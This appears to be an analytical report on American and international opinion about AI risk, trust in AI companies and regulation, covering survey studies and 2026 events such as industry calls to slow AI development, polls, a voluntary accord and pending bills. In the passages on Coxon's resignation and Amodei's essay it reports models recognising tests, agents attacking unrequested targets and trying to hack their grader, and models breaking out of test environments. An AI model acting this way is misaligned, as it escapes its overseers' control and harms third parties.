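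This distrust could spread to everything the companies say, including their requests for regulation. In August 2026, Amodei said that Americans always suspect the big technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Common Dreams, 2026). A voter with that suspicion might assume that a testing law Anthropic favors is another trick. But distrust could also make voters want outside oversight, which they would see less need for if they thought the companies were careful.

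Polls often find low trust in AI companies and high support for rules. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, trust was at 24 percent and support at 86 percent. This shows that distrust hasn't destroyed support, but it doesn't establish the second prediction. If support for independent standards were 86 percent both among people who trust the companies and among people who don't, distrust would make no difference. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare each respondent's answers to both questions.

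### Trust and support in the same people

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. In it, 41 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26 percent for the federal government. Confidence in companies was lower when the question named a particular one.

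Zhang and Dafoe then tested whether trust predicted support for developing AI, measured on a scale from −2 to 2, and found that it didn't. For trust in companies to develop AI, the coefficient was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. Earlier studies of genetically modified food, by contrast, had found that people who distrusted the food industry tended to oppose the technology. But people can support both developing AI and regulating it, and in the same survey 82 percent agreed that AI or robots need careful management. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than four years.

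*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering the question. It uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey asked about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and about banning certain things outright, such as AI smarter than humans and the data centers that could train it.

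Bullock and colleagues measured trust in companies by combining three questions: whether people trusted the companies, whether they thought the makers of language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought the creators of an AI could control it. They measured perceived risk by combining four statements, one of which was that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

The table shows how strongly each attitude predicted support. The "trust only" columns come from a model that includes the three kinds of trust, and the other columns come from a model that adds perceived risk. Both models also control for age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and how often people encounter AI.

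| Attitude | Slowing AI, trust only | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. Among people who share all the background traits and trust government and AI technologies equally, those who trust AI companies more by one standard deviation (about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale) support slowing AI less, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (about 0.4 points).

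In this survey, people who distrusted the companies wanted more restriction, as the second prediction implies. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of the industry generally turns people against regulating it.

When perceived risk is held constant, the coefficient for trust in companies falls by half for slowing AI and disappears for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on how risky AI seems. For example, someone who thinks OpenAI is careless may conclude that AI is dangerous and want restrictions for that reason. If so, holding perceived risk constant hides part of the effect of distrust. But people who already fear AI may distrust the companies because they are building it, in which case the estimate that doesn't control for perceived risk is too large. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

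Perceived risk has by far the largest coefficients. Adding it to the model raises the share of variation in support that the model explains from 28 to 46 percent for slowing AI, and from 20 to 46 percent for bans. So if a warning makes people more afraid of AI but also makes them like the speaker less, these results give no sign that the dislike would cancel out the fear's effect on support.

### Evidence from other countries

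In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference to their answers. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did people who knew more about it.

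These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for perceived risk, and doing so in the American survey also removed much of the link with trust in companies. They also asked whether AI needs any regulation at all, which is much easier to agree with than a ban. When nearly everyone agrees, differences in trust can explain little of the variation in answers.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) has the same ceiling effect. It analyzes telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, 90 percent of whom wanted legal requirements for AI. The paper uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the answers to different questions. The probability of each answer depends on the answers with arrows leading to it. An algorithm chose most of the arrows from the data, although the researchers ruled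 some out in advance, such as any arrow from opinions about AI to a person's age.

The interviewers didn't ask about trust in companies or government, so the study can't test either prediction directly. People's opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules was the best predictor of their support for legal requirements, accounting for 33 percent of the variation. Voting intention accounted for another 13 percent. Even among people who thought the EU's rules were too strict, 73 percent wanted some legal requirements.

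Fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in support for having rules, but was closely tied to how strict people wanted them to be. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48 percent thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Because Germans already think AI needs a law, a warning about loss of control may do more to persuade them that the proposed law is too weak than that a law is needed.

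### Which attitude comes first

None of these surveys shows that distrust causes support for regulation. People who already think industries need strict rules might distrust AI companies for resisting such rules. A third attitude could also produce both the distrust and the support.

Party loyalty could explain a link between trust in AI companies and opposition to regulation. Axios (2026) reports that Republicans have become significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans also tend to be less supportive of regulating AI, so trust in the companies would now correlate with opposition to regulation even if neither affected the other. Bullock and colleagues controlled for political orientation, but a simple comparison of trusting and distrusting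 people in a 2026 poll would not separate the effect of trust from that of party.

Trends over time don't settle whether distrust of AI companies weakens demand for regulation, because people have also become more worried about AI itself. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened. If support for regulation rose over the following months, the reason might be distrust of the industry or worry about the technology. Euronews cites Pew Research figures showing that 52 percent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

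The surveys also don't directly test the first prediction, because they asked about regulation in general. A voter could want AI regulated because she distrusts Anthropic, and for the same reason oppose a particular bill that Anthropic has endorsed. To test the prediction, researchers could describe the same AI testing bill to everyone and randomly tell some people that an AI company supports it, others that an AI company opposes it, and the rest nothing about the companies. If the first prediction is right, the company's support should reduce support for the bill, mostly among people who distrust the company. The company's opposition might even increase support.

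### When companies seem responsible

If distrust makes people want regulation, a company that earns their trust could reduce demand for regulation. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, gives the example of Juul, which stopped selling some sweet and fruity flavors of its nicotine products in stores. He thinks the company did this to prevent a broader ban that would have included mint and menthol.

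Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this strategy in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They first asked people how much they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Then they described a voluntary step companies might take and asked about the strict rules again.

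The voluntary programs varied in how much they required and how many companies took part. A program might require plastic containers to have 30 or 70 percent recycled content, and either half the companies in the industry or all of them joined. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less eager for strict laws, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined.

Malhotra (2019) simulated contests over regulation. The side that wanted regulation won 68 percent of them when there was no voluntary program, 4 percent after a broad and deep program, and 16 percent after a broad but shallow one. These are shares of contests, not of people, so they don't mean that almost everyone changed their minds. But they imply that weak promises from every company reduced that side's wins about four-fifths as much as strong promises did. Malhotra concludes that greenwashing, or pretending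 to be greener than one is, may work if a whole industry does it.

For AI, this suggests that one company's good behavior does little to reduce support for legislation. When Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, its competitors didn't join it, so the delay was the kind of narrow gesture that did least to weaken demand for rules. Hassabis's proposed standards body, which the industry would pay for, is closer to the broad kind. If every large company joined and the standards were mild, voters might well feel somebody had dealt with the problem. Amodei's warnings should have the opposite effect, because he argues that voluntary measures are not enough.

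The comparison with packaging has limits. Recycled plastic reduces waste even if only half the packaging industry uses it, but if only half of AI companies take precautions against a catastrophe, the others could still cause one. Voters who understand this might be harder to satisfy with promises. Participants also read about programs that companies might carry out, without having to wonder whether the companies would cheat. In real life, people have to decide whether to believe an AI company's promise, and most can't check it. Their distrust could therefore sustain demand for a law, because they would be less likely to accept a promise in its place.

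No one seems to have run a version of this experiment about AI. The nearest evidence comes from another part of Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, in which people saw pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The plans varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether they were national or international.

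People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred governments to be in charge. Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, putting safety first raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, compared with only about 3 for putting governments in charge. So people would probably choose a self-regulation plan that promised safety over a government plan that promised innovation. Even the less popular options had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so the public would probably accept self-regulation, at least if the industry talked about safety.

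### Trust in government

Someone who distrusts AI companies can ask the government to control them. But if she also doubts that the government can do it, she has less reason to support a law, however dangerous she thinks AI is. Witte's theory of fear appeals also predicts this, since it holds that people act on a fear when they believe the proposed remedy will work.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were more supportive of restrictions, but this was true only once the researchers held the other kinds of trust constant. By itself, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI. The reason is that people who trust governments tend to trust companies too, and trust in companies goes with less support. A standard formula separates the two:

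coefficient for government = (*g* − *c* × *k*) / (1 − *k*²)

Here *g*, the correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI, is −0.05; *c*, the correlation between trust in companies and that support, is −0.41; and *k*, the correlation between the two kinds of trust, is 0.50. These published values give a coefficient of about +0.21.

That result depends heavily on what "trust" means. Two of the three questions in the measure asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. With only the third question, which asked how much people trust governments, the correlations are −0.28, −0.41 and 0.68, and the coefficient is zero. When Bullock and colleagues ran their own check with that question, also holding trust in AI technologies constant, they got only +0.09. Support for restrictions seems to go mostly with a belief that governments are able to regulate AI, not with general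 trust in governments.

If the coefficients in the table were causal, and a warning made AI seem more dangerous and the companies less trustworthy, both changes would raise support for slowing AI. Only a loss of confidence in government would lower support, and the loss would have to be large. To cancel the effect of a 0.2 standard deviation rise in perceived risk, confidence in government would have to fall by about 0.6 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.49 / 0.16).

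In a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,064 American adults, two-thirds thought the federal government would not adopt policies to ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to a summary in Elektrine's *CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately*. Most Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were split.

People who doubt the government often still want it to act. The British website *UK AI Compass* reports that 80 percent of the public don't trust the government to manage AI and 85 percent want stronger government action. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 65 percent hold both views. The site's opening page doesn't explain how it got the figures, but the combination makes sense, because a person can distrust a government for having done too little. A 2010 study of regulation in general by Philippe Aghion and colleagues,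 as summarized by Zhang and Dafoe, found that people who distrusted others wanted more government regulation, even when they thought the government was corrupt.

In a later study, Hans Pitlik and Luděk Kouba found that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. This suggests that relative trust matters more than the level of trust in either institution. Someone who thinks little of Congress may still want it to regulate OpenAI if she thinks even less of OpenAI.

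This helps explain why the charge of regulatory capture could reduce support for a bill more than the charge that company leaders exaggerate. A voter who thinks Amodei is exaggerating can still want a regulator to oversee him. But a voter who believes David Sacks's claim that Anthropic is using fear to get the rules it wants may expect the regulator to work for Anthropic. She then has no reason to trust the government more than the company, and her distrust of the company becomes a reason to oppose the law.

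## Opinion and politics after the warnings of September 2026

In the five days up to September 12, 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm, the company's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, and leaders of its main rivals agreed with him. On September 12, David Sacks again accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Pollsters started asking Americans about the danger from AI the next day. This was the closest thing so far to a real-world test of the effect of industry warnings, but so much else happened that month that the results are hard to interpret.

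### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. By the next evening his post had more than 115 million views, according to Mills's *Scoop* (2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people. That figure is probably too high, because X can count the same person more than once.

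Coxon was a good witness but not a completely disinterested one. He told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and would profit a little if talk of danger raises the value of AI companies in general.

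Coxon also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he worried about the later effects of the pressure to race, and that models were becoming harder to monitor because they now recognize when someone is testing them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A company using the danger to advertise its carefulness would be unlikely to want a senior employee to write that.

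On September 12, Amodei (2026) asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the software that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

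That would be a catastrophe, but far less severe than extinction. Amodei thought the damage could keep growing as models improved, but his most specific prediction was about an economic disaster. Most of the pollsters who ran surveys afterwards asked about human survival or about AI in general. Their results are therefore a rough guide to how people reacted to Coxon's warning, and a less reliable guide to how they reacted to Amodei's.

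Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

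Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk reposted the essay within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

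Others in the industry were less enthusiastic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should make its own models safe and already had a reason to, given the threat of lawsuits. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Huang had an obvious interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who would have to slow down.

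Altman also said that by pacing he meant progress that was still rapid but slower than it could be. The agreement of September 12 was therefore broad but vague. None of the four men had said how much progress should slow, and only the plan for outside evaluators, which OpenAI also committed to, was definite enough to check.

### What the pollsters found

Politico's poll was the quickest. Its pollster, Public First, which is separate from the political group of the same name that Anthropic funds, surveyed Americans online from September 13 to 15. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the figure that made the news. Seventeen percent thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 percent saw a small risk, and 7 percent saw none. This breakdown comes from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) by Sputnik,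 a Russian state news agency, so it deserves some caution, but the first two figures do add up to 63 percent.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) concluded that most Americans believed what AI leaders had told them. But people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified, and many of them may have held that view for years.

On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Most were worried that models would act on their own to harm people. They also worried about jobs but were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

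YouGov found that concern about AI was increasing in both the United States and Britain. It polled Americans for the Economist from September 18 to 21 and reported the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Fifty-three percent of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings.

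The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from its randomly sampled panel from September 24 to 28. The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That fits the MaxDiff test of 2025, in which messages about existential risk did better with the youngest adults than with most other groups.

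Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, has the most detailed results. Most Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Twenty-five percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, the loss of control that Coxon and Amodei were describing.

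Quinnipiac found that 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, and 74 percent thought it very important. Eighty-six percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards and 9 percent opposed it, even though the question mentioned that the standards might slow development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety.

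### Did people think the warnings were sincere?

The polls measure belief in the danger better than they measure belief in the people who describe it. In the closest question, from Quinnipiac, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but the question didn't ask whether those leaders mean what they say.

If 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74 percent distrusted AI company leaders, then at least 47 percent (73 + 74 − 100) took the danger seriously without trusting the executives who warn of it. By the same arithmetic, at least 60 percent both distrusted the leaders and supported independent standards.

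These people may have believed the warnings despite who gave them, or they may have become worried for other reasons, such as the hacking incidents. To tell which, a pollster would have to ask people whether they thought the September warnings were honest, exaggerated or self-serving, and compare the answers with their views on regulation.

### Comparison with earlier polls

The numbers after September look dramatic, but most of them resemble numbers from before. The table sets each result beside the nearest earlier one.

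| Subject | Earlier poll | September 2026 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to humanity | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed (Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023) | 73% concerned, 25% not (Quinnipiac) | No |
| A pause in development | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | 48% for, 31% against (Politico) | No |
| Stopping until AI is safe | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) | 30% for stopping, 47% for slowing down (Quinnipiac) | No |
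| Harm or good in daily life | Similar to September (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% more harm, 34% more good (Quinnipiac) | Yes |

The rise from 61 to 73 percent in the first row is probably smaller than it seems. In 2023, 17 percent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, while only 2 percent took no side in 2026. Among people who took a side, 61 / (61 + 22), or 73 percent, saw a threat in 2023, and 73 / (73 + 25), or 74 percent, were concerned in 2026. This comparison doesn't support the idea that the September warnings caused a large shift in public opinion, though it can't rule out a change, because one question was about a belief and the other about a feeling.

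Support for a pause was, if anything, slightly lower than in spring 2023. Politico's question included one reason for a pause, that AI systems were already advanced enough, and one against, that AI could bring benefits. That wording differs enough from the Rethink Priorities question to account for a few points in either direction.

The drop from 64 percent to 30 in the third row comes mostly from the choices each survey offered, and a large majority opposed rapid development in both. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, while Quinnipiac asked about powerful AI systems and let people choose a slowdown instead of a stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent chose one or the other. In the institute's survey, only 5 percent supported the fast, lightly regulated development then under way.

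That leaves one question that a pollster asked the same way before and after. Quinnipiac describes its September result on harm and good as "little changed" from March. Polls of normal size can't detect a small change, because the errors of both polls affect the comparison:

margin of error on a change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The margin of error on the change between two polls is about 4.1 points if each poll has a margin of 2.9 points, like AP-NORC's. So the warnings could have moved opinion by 2 or 3 points without anyone being able to tell.

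The question was also poorly suited to detecting the warnings' effect, because it asked about people's day-to-day lives. Someone who had just become convinced that AI might cause a disaster in 2030 could still expect it to be useful at work until then. The flat result suggests that the warnings didn't make people more negative about AI in general, but it is much weaker evidence on whether people became more afraid of losing control of it.

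YouGov's reports of rising concern in both countries are better evidence of a real change. YouGov also asked about a subject closer to that of the warnings, so its results don't contradict Quinnipiac's. But an increase measured in late September could have begun at any time since the pollster's previous poll, including during the summer's hacking incidents.

### Why September was not a clean test

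Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations. These incidents could have increased public worry directly, and they also contributed to the warnings, since Amodei gave one of them as a reason for his essay. When an event causes both a warning and a change in opinion, the two will be correlated even if the warning itself has no effect on opinion.

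The public also heard denials almost at once. By the time Politico's pollster began work on September 13, President Trump was telling reporters that the dangers wouldn't happen, and on the 14th he called them a hoax. Any effect the poll measured was therefore the combined effect of the warnings, the denials and several days of headlines about both.

AI was already an election issue for other reasons. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) describes Americans in both parties complaining about the farmland, water and electricity that data centers use. A voter angry about her electricity bill may well tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, whatever she thinks of extinction. Support for safety standards was also already high in June, so the warnings had little room to raise it.

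Researchers could have learned more by interviewing the same people before and after, and comparing those who had heard the warnings with those who hadn't:

effect = change among people who heard − change among people who did not

Suppose, hypothetically, that support for mandatory testing rose from 80 to 85 percent among people who heard the warnings and from 70 to 73 percent among the others. The estimated effect would be 2 points, because 3 of the 5 points would probably have occurred without the warnings. Even this estimate would be too high, because the people who heard about Coxon surely also heard more about the hacking. Randomized experiments avoid this problem, so the experiments on warnings remain better evidence about their effect than anything that happened in September. The events of September do show how politicians respond, which no experiment can reproduce.

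### The president and his allies

On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, Trump was at a golf tournament in Ireland. ABC News quotes him blaming unnamed "negative forces" for the alarm. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but gave no details, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day, in a live phone call with Huang at a conference in Los Angeles, he called the danger a hoax. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

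Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them. The case for believing the warnings also starts from how unusual this is, but Trump concluded that something dishonest must be going on, because no honest business would do it. His reaction illustrates how little a warning against the speaker's own interest can persuade a listener who is more certain about how businesses behave than about the danger.

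In a post that Berkowitz quotes, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, the public would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". In another post, he said the companies weren't being purely altruistic, because they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

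Sacks's point about liability works against him. A company that fears lawsuits over a devastating cyberattack must think its models could help cause one, so he described a selfish reason for the companies to be sincere. But he was right that a company doesn't need a law to slow down on its own. Anthropic partly met his challenge when it delayed training for six weeks in November.

Critics with very different politics, such as Lennard and Serazio, were also unconvinced. Huamani reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed that the industry must develop advanced AI safely, but wrote in his own essay that Anthropic made the risks worse by treating its model Claude too much like a person.

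The proposal also met resistance abroad. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Trump and Chinese state media each concluded that the slowdown would mainly benefit the other country. These conclusions contradict each other, which suggests that neither had much interest in the details. Amodei had written that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

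### Congress in September

The warnings helped some politicians who already wanted strict rules. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, citing as evidence that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Common Dreams reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Former President Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI, but his examples were safety, children and lost jobs.

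Sanders wanted far more than Amodei, who had written that pacing doesn't mean halting. An executive who warns of catastrophe to get a slowdown can therefore end up supplying quotations to people who want a ban. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have put safety first in public to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. This is plausible, though they could also have been frightened, and it implies that they expected the government to act whether or not they asked.

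Republican leaders were more cautious than Trump but no more specific. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted "some guardrails" that would let the country keep its lead over China, and proposed one big meeting with the industry. He said "we don't need everybody to panic right now". Legislators begged him to keep the House in session, but members went home for the last part of September. Garekar found no firm plans in Congress to regulate.

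The government did have some power to restrict models. In June, the administration had banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around the models' cybersecurity protections. It had to use export control law because there was no AI safety law. The same month, Trump had signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

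### The lawsuit and the accord

On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers, and a subscriber who pays for the best available model arguably loses something if the companies agree to improve it more slowly.

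Plaintiffs in such cases usually have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives who separately reach the same opinion haven't made one. But Musk, Altman and Hassabis had publicly endorsed the same essay on the same day, which gave the plaintiffs strong evidence. The warnings impressed the public more because rivals shared them, but this also made them a legal liability.

Amodei's essay had said that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. He had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

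The suit weakens part of Sacks's argument. A company can slow down on its own, but companies that agree to slow down together risk a lawsuit, so they have a good reason to ask for a law or a waiver even if they don't want to shut out competitors. A request for government involvement therefore isn't by itself a sign of regulatory capture, though this doesn't prove that the companies' motives are pure.

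On September 29, fifteen days after Trump called the danger a hoax, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with him, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses the administration's new term for all AI, which an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls would follow by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

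The accord gives each side something. Its outside auditors resemble the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, though visiting auditors may learn much less than evaluators with a company laptop and an office. Meta and Nvidia are among the six companies, although Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a slowdown two weeks earlier, which suggests that the commitments don't require one. The companies can also withdraw, because the accord is voluntary.

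The accord could nevertheless make a law less likely. The packaging experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggest that even weak promises can reduce demand for strict laws if a whole industry makes them, and the accord is much closer to an industry-wide promise than any single company's gesture is. It is unknown whether the accord had this effect on the public, because the AP-NORC interviews ended the day before the signing and the Politico and YouGov polls ended earlier. A pollster could find out by telling half the respondents about the accord before asking everyone whether Congress should require safety standards.

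### The bills pending in December

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require of developers:

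- The FRONTIER Act, in a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

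These proposals show the companies' influence. They include the power to block dangerous models, which Amodei asked for in June, and the MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles the license that Altman wanted in 2023. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and limits on capability growth closely match the first two steps of Amodei's September plan, except that the evaluators would work for the government. In November, Amodei followed his essay with principles for AI legislation.

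But the bills also differ from what a captured legislature would have written. OpenAI had asked Congress to override stronger state laws, and none of the bills would do so. The liability rule would expose developers to the lawsuits that Sacks thought they were trying to avoid. If the companies issued their warnings to obtain convenient rules, they were only partly succeeding. The drafts could still change a great deal, since lobbyists usually do much of their work after a bill appears, as they did with California's SB 1047.

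### Was there a backlash?

There is little sign that public support for regulation fell after the warnings. Quinnipiac later measured 86 percent support for safety standards, which is almost impossible to reconcile with a large fall. The AI Policy Institute had found 78 percent support in June, though it asked a different question. A small fall, or a larger one in support for a pause, could have gone unnoticed.

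Republican politicians reacted with hostility, but this is more accurately described as resistance than backlash, since most of it predated the warnings. Trump had revoked President Biden's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and six months later his administration published a plan for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture since October 2025. After the warnings, both men repeated views they already held. Policy then moved slightly in the direction the companies had asked for, since the accord commits six of them to outside audits that the June order had not required.

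The greater danger may be that Republican voters' opinions change over the longer term. Many voters take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, and in September the best-known Republican in the country told them the threat was invented. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. YouGov found a 24-point gap on whether the risks were very serious.

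In May 2023 the difference was reversed, with Trump voters 10 points more likely than Biden voters to see AI as a threat to humanity. The questions aren't the same, and the reversal probably began well before September, because Republicans' trust in AI companies had been growing for some time. But the reversal suggests that concern about AI can become partisan.

So far the parties disagree more about how much to worry than about what to do. Even among Republicans, more than half thought AI was developing too fast. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be important aims of government policy. Republicans gave more weight to the economy and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. A bill that opponents could describe as a gift to China would probably divide voters much more sharply than one voters knew only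 as a way to keep AI under human control.

### Why approval has not become law

The argument about China also helps explain why support that looks overwhelming in a poll is weaker in Congress. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14 percent thought the reverse. When Politico's pollster asked about a similar choice but mentioned other countries, Sputnik reports, 43 percent said they would accept the United States falling behind for safer systems, and 37 percent said they would accept the risks in order to lead.

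Safety led by 67 points in one poll and 6 in the other. The samples and dates also differed, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most people seem to want safety even if it slows progress, but hesitate if it means losing to a rival. Legislators who vote for a slowdown can expect their opponents to say it means losing to a rival, so the 6-point lead is probably a better guide to the politics than the 67-point one.

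Legislators also can't tell from this approval which bill to pass. Someone who wants companies to meet independent standards could support any of the three proposals, or could think the voluntary accord was enough. The bills differ on whether a developer needs permission to release a model, which also divided OpenAI's plan from Amodei's in June, and almost every respondent could favor guardrails without having an opinion on that question.

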